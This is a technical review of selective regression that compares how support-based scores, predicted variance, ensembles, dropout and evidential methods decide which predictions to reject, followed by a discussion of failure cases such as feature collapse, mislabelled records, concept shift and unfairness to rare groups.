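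A selector has to reject predictions where data are scarce, and there the prior can decide the outcome. Suppose a linear model has one training example, at x = 0, with a noise variance of 0.01. If the intercept has a prior variance of 1, the example almost determines it but gives no information about the slope. At x = 3 the expected regret is 9 times the prior variance of the slope, plus 0.01. This is 0.91 if the slope's prior variance is 0.1, and 9.01 if it is 1. With δ = 1, the selector accepts the prediction under the first prior and rejects it under the second.

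Franc and Paplham tested the rule on simulated cubic curves over 3,000 trials. For every training set size, it gave a lower average regret across acceptance rates than rejecting by total variance or by estimated noise. Total variance did almost as well with few examples, because most of it was epistemic, but behaved like the noise estimate with many. The simulation drew the curves' coefficients from the selector's prior, so the prior was always right. In the one-example case above, a designer who assumes a prior variance of 0.1 when the true slope is 1 accepts the prediction at x = 3 and incurs a regret of about 9, ten times what the rule computed.

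## Measured comparisons on regression tasks

Franc and Paplham's simulation uses data that matches a selector's assumptions. Experiments with real images, tables and crystals do not, and their ranking of methods depends strongly on which inputs the test set contains and how the designer sets the threshold.

*How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) compared support scores with variance scores on 12 image datasets. For each dataset, a network predicts a single number from a 64 × 64 image, such as the number of cells in a microscope picture.

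### Interval coverage without a selector

Gustafsson and colleagues first tested five methods that answer every query: fixed-width conformal intervals, an ensemble of five networks, a network that outputs a mean and a variance, an ensemble of five such networks, and a network that outputs the two ends of an interval. They adjusted each method's intervals so that exactly 90% contained the true value on validation images. They then measured this percentage on the test images.

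Interval coverage was 90% or 91% for all five methods on the two datasets without a shift. On a dataset where the training images contained 50 to 150 cells and the test images 1 to 200, coverage fell to between 50% and 59%, dropping step by step as the range of cell counts in the test images widened. No method reached 90% on any of the six real datasets. The conformal guarantee did not hold because the shifts broke its assumption of exchangeability.

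### Selection on synthetic images

Next, Gustafsson and colleagues added selectors to the networks that output a mean and a variance. For a single network they tried three scores:

- the density of the image's features under a mixture of four normal distributions, fitted to the features of the training images
- the average distance to the 10 nearest training images in feature space
- the variance that the network predicts

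For an ensemble, they tried the feature density averaged over the five members, and the variance of the members' means, called "disagreement" in the tables below. They set each threshold so that the selector accepted 95% of the validation images, and used the same threshold for the test images.

The synthetic datasets consist of images in which the network has to count cells or predict the angle of a chair. The training data lack the smallest and largest target values in the "tails" versions and the middle ones in the "gap" versions. Each entry gives the interval coverage in per cent, followed by the acceptance rate in brackets.

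| Dataset | One network, no selector | Density | Neighbours | Predicted variance | Ensemble, no selector | Ensemble density | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, no shift | 90 | 91 (95) | 90 (95) | 90 (96) | 90 | 90 (95) | 90 (95) |
| Cells, tails | 54 | 89 (54) | 86 (57) | 69 (69) | 59 | 88 (54) | 66 (75) |
| Cells, gap | 66 | 89 (49) | 87 (54) | 65 (97) | 71 | 90 (49) | 68 (91) |
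| Chairs, no shift | 90 | 90 (97) | 90 (98) | 90 (96) | 91 | 91 (97) | 91 (95) |
| Chairs, tails | 62 | 90 (66) | 86 (70) | 65 (92) | 62 | 90 (65) | 75 (77) |
| Chairs, gap | 69 | 91 (65) | 91 (67) | 69 (98) | 73 | 91 (65) | 79 (77) |

The density selector nearly restored the intended 90% coverage on every shifted dataset. If the test images cover the full range evenly, half of the cell images and two thirds of the chair images have values that also occur in training. The selector accepted similar shares, 54% and 49% of the shifted cell images and 66% and 65% of the shifted chair images. It seems to have kept the images with values that occur in training and rejected the rest. This would explain the restored coverage, because the images it kept resemble the validation images, on which the intervals were right.

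The figures for the cells with missing tails also give the interval coverage of the rejected images. Of every 1,000 test images, about 544 had an interval that contained the true value. About 477 of these were among the 537 accepted images, which leaves about 67 among the 463 rejected images, or 14%.

Filtering by predicted variance barely helped in the gaps. It accepted 97% of the cell images and 98% of the chair images, and interval coverage did not improve. The network had no training images in the gaps, so it could not learn that its errors there would be large. Ensemble disagreement helped with the chairs but not with the gap in the cell counts.

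### Selection on real images

The same selectors did much less for the real datasets:

| Task and shift | One network, no selector | Density | Neighbours | Predicted variance | Ensemble, no selector | Ensemble density | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth from satellite images, other African countries | 84 | 85 (94) | 85 (93) | 85 (93) | 87 | 87 (94) | 85 (87) |
| Heart volume, contracted to relaxed hearts | 73 | 75 (71) | 74 (91) | 75 (69) | 80 | 80 (65) | 76 (69) |
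| Brain tumour size, other scans from the same collection | 87 | 88 (97) | 89 (95) | 88 (98) | 87 | 87 (99) | 88 (98) |
| Skin lesion size, Austria to Australia | 80 | 82 (85) | 81 (93) | 80 (78) | 82 | 83 (84) | 82 (78) |
| Area of cell nuclei, other hospitals and staining | 59 | 60 (91) | 61 (85) | 59 (100) | 55 | 55 (88) | 56 (95) |
| Area of buildings, US cities to rural Austria | 70 | 77 (65) | 65 (84) | 73 (71) | 81 | 85 (69) | 84 (57) |

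On the heart images, the density selector rejected 29% of the test set, but interval coverage rose only from 73% to 75%. By the same arithmetic as before, coverage on the rejected images was about 68%. The selector detected a change in the data, but coverage was only slightly lower on the images it rejected than on those it kept.

Selection by neighbours made results worse on the building images. It rejected 16% of the images because their features were unusual, but the intervals for roughly 95% of these contained the true value.

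Selecting predictions by ensemble disagreement also lowered interval coverage in some cases, from 80% to 76% on the heart images and from 87% to 85% on the wealth data. A likely reason is that disagreement widens the ensemble's intervals, so the selector keeps predictions with narrow intervals, and misses also tended to occur in narrow intervals in Rubi and Katz's tests.

Gustafsson and colleagues don't know why density works well on the synthetic images but poorly on the real ones. They suggest that real images may need a better model of the input distribution than a simple density in feature space. They tried two and eight normal distributions instead of four, 5 and 20 neighbours instead of 10, and a different distance measure, but none of these made a consistent difference. Spectral normalisation did not significantly improve the results either.

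The makeup of the test sets probably matters. Each synthetic test set mixes familiar and unfamiliar images, so a good selector can keep the familiar ones. In several of the real datasets, the entire test set comes from another place. A selector for the Australian skin images has no Austrian images to keep, so it can restore 90% only by finding the Australian images on which the network still works. Rarity in feature space may be of little help in identifying those images.

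A second possibility is concept shift. The nuclei images come from three collections, each with its own outlines of the nuclei. If the annotators drew these outlines differently, the correct answer for the same image depends on the collection, and no score computed only from the input can detect this. Gustafsson and colleagues have no explanation for why fixed-width conformal intervals kept an interval coverage of 84% on the nuclei data, compared with 59% for the single network that predicts its own variance.

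Repeating most of the experiments with 80% and 95% intervals gave similar patterns. For instance, with 80% intervals on the cells with missing tails, the density selector raised interval coverage from 47% to 79%.

### Neuron activations against ensembles and dropout

More recent results are partly consistent with these findings but leave the question about real images open. *Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation* (Franke, Förster and colleagues, 2026) adapts a support score called neuron activation coverage from classification to regression. "Coverage" in this name does not refer to interval coverage or the acceptance rate.

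The method's knowledge base is a histogram for every neuron in the chosen layers, filled by running known examples through the trained network. The method multiplies each neuron's output by a gradient, which measures how strongly that output affects the distance between the prediction and the average prediction, and then maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. At prediction time, a neuron contributes a high value if its current state was common among the known examples. The method averages these values within each layer, adds the layer averages, and uses the inverse of the total as the uncertainty.

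Each histogram covers one neuron, so the score can miss an unusual combination of states that are each common on their own. However, the method needs only one trained network and no search through stored examples.

Franke and colleagues compared the activation score with an ensemble of ten networks and with dropout using ten passes, on ten tabular regression datasets. In one test, they created unfamiliar inputs by adding about four standard deviations to every variable of a real example. They measured how well each score correlated with whether an input was artificial. The activation score had the highest correlation on six datasets.

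In a second test, Franke and colleagues used only ordinary test data and measured each score's correlation with the squared error. This time the activation score had the lowest correlation on seven of the ten. They reasonably interpret this as a sign that the score responds specifically to unfamiliar inputs, but the low correlation is a serious weakness for a selector that has to keep errors low on ordinary inputs.

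The first test is also easy for a support score, because shifting each of nine independent variables by four standard deviations moves an input 12 standard deviations from where it started. The activation score had a further advantage because Franke and colleagues tuned its settings on artificial inputs of the same kind. The shifted inputs have no correct labels, so the test measures whether a score detects them but not whether rejecting them avoids errors.

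### Inside and outside the training range

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* compares four methods on a curve with one input, where the training data cover only part of the range. The methods are a Gaussian process, conformal intervals around a neural network, a mean-field Bayesian network, and a repulsive ensemble, whose training objective penalises members for being too similar.

When the test points came only from the training range, all four methods had interval coverage close to each intended level. When the test set also included points outside that range, the coverage of all four clearly deviated from the intended levels. The errors divided by the predicted standard deviation, which should have a spread of about 1, were also more spread out for every method the overview checked this way.

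This agrees with what Gustafsson and colleagues found for images and extends the finding to the Gaussian process. But the experiment doesn't test rejection, which only requires ranking queries by how doubtful they are. In the running example, a Gaussian process with a poorly chosen length scale can have badly wrong intervals at 7 and still rank 7 as the most doubtful query.

### Sixty-nine tables without a shift

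When training and test data come from the same source, inputs far from the training data are rare, and a rejection method mainly has to find noisy or difficult ones. Pugnana, Mougan and Nielsen (2023), in *Model Agnostic Explainable Selective Regression via Uncertainty Estimation*, studied this case on 69 randomly split tabular datasets. They set each threshold on a calibration set, for target acceptance rates from 99% to 50%.

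Their own method trains the predictor on many bootstrap samples. It combines the spread of these predictions with an estimate of the noise, and uses the variance or the width of the resulting distribution as the score. They compared it with three alternatives:

- the variance rule of Denis and colleagues, with residuals from the training data
- the same rule with residuals from cross-validation
- the width of conformal intervals

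With boosted decision trees as the predictor and a target acceptance rate of 50%, the bootstrap scores reduced the mean squared error by about 45% on average. The variance rule with training residuals reduced it by about 11%.

Part of that gap comes from the scoring. Pugnana and colleagues counted a run as zero improvement if its acceptance rate fell more than five percentage points short of the target. Only about 41% of the variance rule's runs met this requirement, compared with roughly 90% or more for the other methods. If the same shares hold at the 50% target, the average reduction among runs that met the requirement would be about 26% for the variance rule and 50% for the bootstrap. The bootstrap would still lead, but by a factor of two instead of four.

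The rest of the gap arises because boosted trees can nearly memorise their training data, which leaves tiny residuals. With linear regression, which cannot do this, the variance rule ranked first, although its lead over its cross-validated version and the bootstrap variance was not statistically significant. With random forests, all the methods except conformal width were indistinguishable. So the best score depends on the predictor, even on the same data.

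Pugnana and colleagues also examined which variables drive rejection. They added a random variable to a dataset of house prices, trained a logistic regression to imitate the selector's decisions, and then shifted one variable at a time. Shifting the living area changed the explanation of the decisions about 30 times as much as shifting the random variable. A distance computed over all variables would have changed in both cases. The evidence is indirect because the output of a logistic regression keeps changing as a variable moves further, while the output of boosted trees stops changing once the variable passes their last split.

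### SelectiveNet and dropout

*SelectiveNet* (2019) compared a learned selector with dropout and described it as the first alternative to dropout and ensembles for selective regression with neural networks. One network has an output for the prediction and another for the decision to accept it. The training loss is the selective risk plus a penalty on the squared shortfall when the acceptance rate is below its target. A third output, discarded after training, is trained to predict every training example. Without it, the network would focus on the examples it accepts before learning useful features.

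*SelectiveNet* reports an advantage over dropout in both regression and classification. Its regression test used a single dataset of 1,030 concrete mixtures, described by their ingredients and age. The dropout score in that test came from 200 passes with a dropout rate of 5%. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, when 80% of images were accepted, the SelectiveNet network misclassified 0.86% of those, compared with 1.08% for dropout.

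One small table is thin evidence about regression in general, and the comparison has no bearing on inputs from elsewhere.

### Evidential regression on crystals

In *Evidential Deep Regression for Universal Density Functional Theory Hamiltonian Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) predict the Hamiltonian of a crystal, a matrix from which physicists calculate the energies the crystal's electrons can have. An exact calculation is slow, so it helps to know which predictions to check.

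One study compared evidential regression with an ensemble of four networks, dropout with four passes, and a single network that outputs a mean and a variance. All were trained on 4,000 crystal structures and tested on 500 others from the same collection. Evidential regression ranked the structures by error about as well as the ensemble, and better than the other two. It was the best at identifying the 10% of structures with the largest errors. The ensemble made the most accurate predictions, but took four times as much computation.

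Liu and colleagues then trained only the evidential model on 43,915 structures and rejected the most uncertain of 5,478 test structures. The table gives the squared error per atom, in eV², for the structures that remained.

| Share rejected | Mean | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.47 | 0.26 | 16.63 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.23 | 4.94 |
| 15% | 0.62 | 0.21 | 3.72 |
| 20% | 0.51 | 0.20 | 2.93 |

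Rejecting the first 10% of predictions cuts the mean error by more than half but hardly changes the median. The rejected predictions must have had a mean error of about 8.7, or 13 times that of the rest. A few very bad predictions account for most of the average error, and rejecting by score removes many of them.

These results conflict less with the criticism of evidential regression than they might seem to, because Liu and colleagues use the total variance as their score. They do not test its epistemic part because they regard the split between epistemic and aleatoric variance as disputed. They also changed the penalty on evidence, where Meinert and colleagues had located the problem, so that large errors early in training can't dominate it. More training data did not reliably improve the ranking. As the share of the training set used rose from 1% to 50%, the average error of the matrix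 entries fell from 6.93 to 0.78 meV, but the rank correlation between uncertainty and error moved between 0.64 and 0.91 without rising steadily.

The comparison of the four methods did not use test data deliberately shifted away from the training data. Liu and colleagues also tested the evidential model on 636 structures generated by another AI model. The rank correlation was 0.74 on these structures, compared with 0.81 on the ordinary test set. They kept only structures for which two further computations had succeeded, which may have removed some of the most unusual ones.

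### How the test affects the ranking

The designer of a test can make either approach win by choosing the inputs. Suppose a test set contains two kinds of input in equal numbers, and the selector has to reject half. In one version, the two kinds differ only in noise, with average squared errors of 0.04 and 4. Rejecting by neighbour count then leaves the average error at 2.02, while rejecting by an accurate variance estimate lowers it to 0.04. In another version, the inputs with large errors lie far from the training data, but the members of an ensemble agree on them. Rejecting by neighbour count then lowers the error to 0.04, while rejecting by ensemble disagreement leaves it at 2.02 or makes it worse.

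In the published results, support scores did best when Gustafsson and colleagues removed part of the target range and when Franke and colleagues moved the inputs far from the training data. On ordinary test data, without such a shift, the activation score had little relation to the error. Wiener and El-Yaniv's experiments with linear models, described earlier, also had no shift, and in them disagreement between models that fit the data well worked better than distance to the nearest training example.

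The comparison also depends on the threshold. With fixed thresholds on the cells with missing tails, the density selector accepted 54% of the images with an interval coverage of 89%, while the variance selector accepted 69% with a coverage of 69%. Per 1,000 images, they accepted about the same number of correct intervals (477 and 475), but the density selector accepted about 59 wrong ones and the variance selector 216. If a stricter threshold had lowered the variance selector's acceptance rate to 54%, its coverage could have reached 89% in the best case, where it rejected only wrong intervals. If its score carried no further information, coverage would have stayed at 69%. The reported numbers don't determine what its coverage would have been.

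On the heart images, the two selectors happened to have similar acceptance rates, 71% and 69%, and their interval coverage was nearly the same. Across all 12 datasets, Gustafsson and colleagues found that every selector with better average interval coverage also had a lower average acceptance rate.

A fixed threshold is the more realistic test for a system that nobody adjusts after installation. The designer sets the threshold on familiar data, and the inputs change later. If the score then leads the system to reject half of the new inputs, that is useful, but a comparison at equal acceptance rates would not show it. Equal rates are the better test if, for example, a hospital can review only 20% of its images by hand and resets the threshold to match.

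The choice of measure can also favour one method over the other. Gustafsson and colleagues chose interval coverage because a score can rank predictions perfectly while its scale is far too small. But if a prediction is wrong by 50 cells and its interval is wide enough to contain the true value, rejecting it avoids a large error and also lowers the interval coverage of the remaining predictions. Variance scores tend to reject such predictions. Gustafsson and colleagues' tables don't give the error of the accepted test predictions, a measure on which the variance scores might have done better.

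Finally, the comparisons do not always test the competing methods at their best. The dropout scores above come from 4, 10 and 200 passes. For normally distributed outputs, the standard deviation of a variance estimate is 82% of the true variance with four passes, 47% with ten and 10% with 200. Averaging over the many atoms in a crystal reduces this error, but dropout with four passes is still a weak version of the method.

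### Results by condition

| Condition | What the study compared | Which did better | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images, part of the target range missing from training, fixed thresholds | Feature density, neighbours, predicted variance, ensemble disagreement | Feature density, then neighbours | Gustafsson and colleagues |
| Real images, mostly from other places or conditions, fixed thresholds | The same scores | Density beat predicted variance on all six, mostly by little; no selector reached 90% | Gustafsson and colleagues |
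| Tabular inputs moved far away | Neuron activations, ensemble, dropout | Neuron activations on 6 of 10 datasets | Franke and colleagues |
| Errors on ordinary tabular data | The same scores | Ensemble and dropout; neuron activations came last on 7 of 10 | Franke and colleagues |
| One input, outside the training range | Intervals from a Gaussian process, conformal prediction, a Bayesian network and a repulsive ensemble | None kept the intended interval coverage; no test of rejection | *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* |
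| 69 tables, no shift, equal target acceptance rates | Bootstrap, residual models, conformal width | Bootstrap with boosted trees; little difference with random forests | Pugnana and colleagues |
| Concrete strength | Learned selector, dropout | Learned selector | *SelectiveNet* |
| Crystals, no deliberate shift | Evidential regression, ensemble, dropout, predicted variance | Evidential regression and the ensemble | Liu and colleagues |
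| Real shift, equal acceptance rates | Support score against ensemble | Not tested | None of these |
| Real shift, error of the accepted predictions | Support score against ensemble | Not tested | None of these |
| No shift, error of the accepted predictions | Support score against bootstrap | Not tested | None of these |
| Any condition | Support score against evidential regression | Not tested | None of these |

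## Wrong predictions that pass the support test, and good ones that fail it

On the building images in Gustafsson and colleagues' tests, the neighbour-based selector mostly rejected predictions with correct intervals. Mistakes like this can come from the distance measure or the stored records. They also occur when a rule requires nearby data even though the model can predict well without them.

### Empty space in high dimensions

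The number of examples needed to fill the input space grows exponentially with the number of variables. Dividing each variable's range into ten equal parts gives 1,000 cells for three variables and 10 billion for ten. A million training examples occupy at most one in 10,000 of those 10 billion cells. If the inputs are spread evenly, a rule that requires a training example in the same cell as the query would reject almost every query.

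Enlarging the neighbourhood makes the neighbours less similar to the query. In ten dimensions, a box that holds 1% of evenly spread data must cover 63% of each variable's range. With 100 independent variables between 0 and 1, the average training example is about 4.1 from a typical query, and the nearest of 10,000 is still about 3.2 away.

Real variables are usually correlated, which reduces the problem. The designer can also measure distance using only a few selected variables, but the score then doesn't reflect unusual values of the others.

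Ensembles and dropout networks can give low uncertainty without nearby training examples. If the outcome is a sum of ten smooth curves, one per variable, 1,000 examples may be enough to learn it, and the members' predictions then agree and are correct even in empty cells. The members can agree just as closely when the outcome has no such structure. A Gaussian process with a short length scale has the same problem as a neighbour count, because its variance stays high for nearly every query.

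### Irrelevant variables

Suppose the outcome depends on only one of 100 independent variables, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two random inputs averages 200, with a standard deviation of 28. If a query's relevant variable is five standard deviations from the mean, its squared distance from the training inputs averages 224. This increase of 24 is smaller than the ordinary variation between pairs of inputs.

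Weighting variables by importance, as Gu and Easwaran do, reveals the shift, but a variable with no effect in the training data may still affect the outcome elsewhere. An ensemble that has learned to ignore the other 99 variables can detect the shift if its members extrapolate differently along the relevant variable.

### Feature collapse

Measuring distance in feature space removes many irrelevant differences, but it can also remove the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, a problem known as feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that learns to separate two clusters of points in a plane. The network squeezes the plane almost onto a line, and a point far from both clusters lands on top of one of them. *A provable control of sensitivity of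 neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) describes detecting unfamiliar inputs as impossible in principle once they overlap with familiar ones in feature space.

Regression networks may be especially prone to collapse. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (Rangamani and Unal, 2026) measured how features vary in networks trained on robot control, driving images, photographs of faces and other data. In the layers nearest the output, almost all the variation lay in as many directions as there were numbers to predict, which means a single direction for a network that estimates age from a face.

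If a bone-age network behaves the same way, its last-layer features lie close to a line, and the position along that line is roughly the predicted age. A foot X-ray with a predicted age of nine would then have many close neighbours, all of them X-rays of nine-year-olds' hands. Checking output support would not help, because the neighbours' labels agree with the prediction. This example is an inference, since Rangamani and Unal studied the shape of the features, not how to detect unfamiliar inputs.

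The collapse depended on weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. On the driving images, networks with little or no weight decay had low training and test errors without fully collapsing. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) reports that strongly collapsed features were associated with higher test errors on five robot locomotion tasks. Weaker weight decay might therefore preserve more information with little loss of accuracy, although the extra feature directions might not respond to unfamiliar inputs.

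Networks also tend to lose features that never vary in training. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers trained on one kind of image, such as tissue slides. The features that distinguish a slide from a satellite photograph don't help to classify slides, so training suppresses them. When Yang and colleagues set a threshold on the Mahalanobis distance to catch 95% of images from other domains, it also rejected an average of 25.6% of familiar images across eight datasets.

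Their remedy uses DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. During training, the classifier also has to predict DINOv2's features, minus the part that separates the classes. This reduced the share of familiar images rejected to 13.9%. Predictions take no longer, but training requires DINOv2, and accuracy on one dataset fell by 4.1 percentage points.

Measuring distance directly in DINOv2's features reduced the share to 1.1%. But when the unseen classes came from the same kind of image, the threshold rejected 81.2% of familiar images with DINOv2's features, compared with 70.1% with the ordinary classifier's. A general-purpose network might therefore detect a foot among hand X-rays but miss an unusual hand.

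*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) tested a training loss that pulls each class into a tighter cluster. The AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images was 0.937 with this loss and 0.948 without it. The evidence is weak because the comparison used one random seed and the difference is close to the spread across seeds.

### Training methods that preserve distances

Deep kernel learning trains a network together with a Gaussian process on its features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trace the collapse in this method to the training objective, which includes the term log|K + σ²I|. Training pushes this term down. For two examples whose features have kernel value ρ, the determinant is (1 + σ²)² − ρ². With σ² = 0.01, this is 1.02 if their features are far apart and 0.02 if they coincide. Training therefore tends to move features together where the network can still fit the labels.

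The remedy is to limit how much the network can shrink or stretch distances. Van Amersfoort and colleagues compare three ways of doing this:

| Method | How it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | penalises gradients that differ from a chosen size | no guarantee, and results depend on the weight of the penalty |
| Spectral normalisation with residual blocks | limits how much each layer can stretch its input | restricts the architecture |
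| Reversible layers | uses only layers whose input can be recovered from their output | needs much more memory and is difficult to train |

They chose spectral normalisation. In a test of distinguishing photographs of objects from photographs of house numbers, one method's AUROC rose from 0.498 to 0.959 with it. But they also changed the network's architecture, which may explain some or all of the improvement. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) kept the basic architecture and added only spectral normalisation and a residual connection. On a similar test, the score of an ensemble of last layers rose from 0.544 to 0.628, and a detector that uses no labels remained worse than chance. Gustafsson and colleagues found no significant benefit on their image regression tasks.

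Even if the network preserves distances between inputs, the last layer can underestimate uncertainty far from the training data. SNGP uses a fixed number of features, so its variance shrinks everywhere if there are enough data. In one of van Amersfoort and colleagues' examples, SNGP's uncertainty in a region without data was large after 1,000 training examples, but after a million it was as small as in regions with data. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) reports the same problem. Van Amersfoort and colleagues avoid it with a different approximation, which uses a small set of artificial inputs to represent the training data.

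Bayesian methods applied only to the last layer inherit any collapse in the layers before it. Separately trained ensemble members may collapse in different ways and so disagree about a foot X-ray, but they will agree if they all discard the same information. Dropout in earlier layers might also produce disagreement. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) tested how methods that label each pixel of a driving scene handle changes in weather and time of day. Ensembles and dropout had better-calibrated uncertainty than most distance-aware single networks.

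### Wrong and repeated records

Support scores treat every stored record as correct. Suppose someone enters the label at 1 in the running example as −0.84 instead of 0.84. The query at 1.2 still has two neighbours within 0.4, so the two-neighbour rule accepts it, but the mean of the three nearest labels falls from 0.77 to 0.21.

Comparing labels reveals this mistake. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the labels at 1 and 1.5 can differ by at most 0.7, but they differ by 1.84. A filter that deletes such records would also delete correct records on either side of a real jump. It would miss an instrument that adds 0.5 to every reading, because a constant offset doesn't change the differences between labels. Finding that error requires comparing the instrument with another one.

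An attacker who can write to the knowledge base needs only two false records with matching labels to satisfy the two-neighbour rule. Requiring more neighbours makes the attack harder but rejects more good predictions. Access controls and signed records avoid this trade-off but add administrative work.

Members of an ordinary ensemble all train on the same false labels and may fit them equally well. If each member trains on a bootstrap sample, it has about a 37% chance of missing any given record, so a single false label can cause disagreement. But if there are ten matching false records, a member has only about a 0.005% chance of missing them all. A Gaussian process with fixed settings doesn't use labels to compute its variance, and dropout has no mechanism for detecting false labels.

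Repeated records make the evidence look stronger than it is. If any two of n records have errors with correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

independent records. Fifty records from one test run are worth about two independent ones if ρ = 0.5, and only 1.1 if ρ = 0.9.

The same applies to calibration. An upper bound of 1% on the error rate from 300 error-free cases assumes that the cases are independent. If they come from six runs, and all predictions within a run are right or wrong together, the bound is 39%. The designer can require neighbours from several runs and keep each run entirely in either the training set or the calibration set. This leads to more rejections.

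When all the data points in a run share an error, every ensemble member can learn it, and a Gaussian process with independent noise treats it as if it averaged out. Resampling whole runs for each ensemble member, or adding an error term for each run to the Gaussian process, helps account for such errors. Dropout has no comparable adjustment.

### Hidden variables and jumps

Two situations can have identical recorded inputs but different outcomes. Suppose a pump's flow is 8 when a valve is open and 2 when it is closed, and nobody records the valve's position. If both cases are common in the training data, the neighbours' labels conflict and the predicted variance is high, so output support and ensembles with predicted variances can both detect the problem. If the valve is closed in only 5% of the records, there is a 36% chance that it was open for all 20 of a query's neighbours, in which case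 their labels agree.

If the valve was always open during training, every method predicts 8 when it is closed. The support score, ensemble disagreement, dropout variance and Gaussian process variance are all calculated from the recorded inputs, so none of them can differ between an open and a closed valve. Detecting the difference requires measuring the valve position or something it affects, which may mean adding a sensor and collecting new training data.

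A jump between neighbouring examples is easier to detect if their labels differ. At normal pressure, water has a density of about 960 kg/m³ at 99 °C, and steam has about 0.6 kg/m³ at 101 °C. A query at 100.5 °C is close to both examples, but their average label, 480 kg/m³, is wrong for both water and steam. A rule that compares labels would reject the query, and ensemble members would probably disagree about where the jump lies. The designer can train separate models for water and steam, but a gap remains wherever the boundary is uncertain.

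Resonance is harder to detect because the labels on either side agree. A machine may vibrate strongly at 1,500 revolutions per minute but only slightly at 1,480 and 1,520. If the data include only the two outer speeds, 1,500 has close neighbours, but an ensemble or a smooth Gaussian process can be confidently wrong there. Engineers need to know where resonances can occur, or test more speeds. An error bound allows for the peak only if its Lipschitz constant is high enough. In one test in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, bounds computed with a tenth of the estimated constant failed 44.5% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the full estimate.

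### Concept shift

Concept shift makes the stored labels wrong for new cases. If a process changes so that every outcome in the running example rises by 0.5, the query at 1.2 still has the same neighbours with the same labels, but the correct answer rises from 0.93 to 1.43. Ensembles, dropout and Bayesian networks trained on the old data also return the same predictions and uncertainties as before.

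The designer needs new labels, including some for accepted predictions. Suppose the share of accepted predictions that miss their tolerance rises from 1% to 10%, and someone checks 30 of them at random. An alarm that goes off at two or more misses has an 82% chance of detecting the change. If the share had stayed at 1%, the alarm would still go off 3.6% of the time. Checking more predictions makes the alarm more reliable but uses up more of the staff time the system was meant to save.

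Deleting records after a fixed period limits the damage, but it also removes valid evidence, particularly about rare conditions that may not recur for years.

### Inputs altered to look familiar

An attacker who knows the network can search for a small change to an unfamiliar input that moves its features close to those of a training example. Virani and colleagues' fixed-radius rule, for instance, accepted some adversarial traffic signs.

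Limiting how much a network can stretch distances makes this attack harder. In the earlier example with ten residual blocks, feature distances are at most 2.6 times input distances, so the attacker must change an input by at least 0.38 to move it by 1 in feature space. With an ensemble, the attacker must fool several networks at once, but a change designed for one network may also work on others trained on the same data. Dropout and Bayesian networks can be attacked too, since an attacker can search for a change that also keeps their variance low.

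An attacker who controls the sensors can replay a recording of normal operation. The input is then identical to a genuine one, so no score computed from it can detect the attack. Authenticated sensors or a second, independent measurement can help, but they require additional equipment.

### Correct extrapolation

A model with the right functional form can be accurate far from its training data. If an engineer knows that the outcome in the running example has the form a · sin(x) + b · cos(x), the eight examples determine a and b almost exactly, and the model correctly predicts 0.66 at 7. The leverage in this model is 0.18 at 1.2, 0.40 at 3 and 0.23 at 7, so 7 is a safer query than 3, but the two-neighbour rule rejects both.

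The designer can fix this by accounting for the function's period when measuring distance. The function repeats every 2π, so 7 is equivalent to 0.72, which has training inputs 0.22 and 0.28 away and passes the two-neighbour rule. But if the oscillation actually dies out over time, this adjustment lets wrong predictions pass.

Without knowledge of the law, rejecting the query at 7 is reasonable even if the prediction happens to be right. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, define epistemic uncertainty as the expected regret over all functions that remain plausible after seeing the data. Under squared loss, this is

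variance of the plausible functions + (their mean − prediction)²

The Gaussian process from the earlier example has a mean of −0.09 and a variance of 0.95 at the input 7. If this process describes the plausible functions, even the correct prediction of 0.66 has an expected regret of 0.95 + 0.75² = 1.51.

Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods on 13 tabular datasets with real inputs and artificial outcomes, for which they could compute the expected regret. Most methods tracked the variance of the plausible functions more closely than the full expected regret, so they missed the predictor's bias. SNGP was among the two best methods, despite its problem with very large datasets.

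Ensembles and Bayesian models that include the right law can accept a correct extrapolation. They can also accept a wrong one if all their members extrapolate the same way.

### Groups that are rare in the data

Neighbour rules reject a larger share of queries from small groups. Suppose queries from a large group have an average of ten training examples within the radius, and queries from a group with a twentieth as much data have an average of 0.5. If the counts follow Poisson distributions with these averages, the two-neighbour rule accepts 99.95% of queries from the large group and 9% from the small one. In a hospital, about 91% of patients from the small group would have to wait for a manual reading. Lowering the threshold for them would mean accepting predictions with less evidence, while collecting more data would take time and money.

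Rejecting the most uncertain predictions can increase the error for a minority group, even when its members are accepted as often as the majority. In *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021) predicted annual medical expenses and rejected the patients with the highest estimated variance. As they accepted fewer patients, the error fell for women, the majority in this dataset, but rose for men.

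They explain this with an artificial example. Two inputs, X₁ and X₂, are uniform between 0 and 1, and the expected outcome is X₁ + X₂ for everyone. The noise variance is 0.1X₁ + 0.15X₂ for the 90% majority and 0.1X₁ + 0.15(1 − X₂) for the minority. The variance estimated from everyone mostly reflects the majority, so the selector prefers low values of X₂, where the minority's outcomes are the most variable. The expected squared errors are:

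| Rule | Acceptance rate | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all | 100% | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Reject high variance given X₁ and X₂ | 50% | 0.082 | 0.140 | 0.088 |
| Reject high variance given X₁ only | 50% | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

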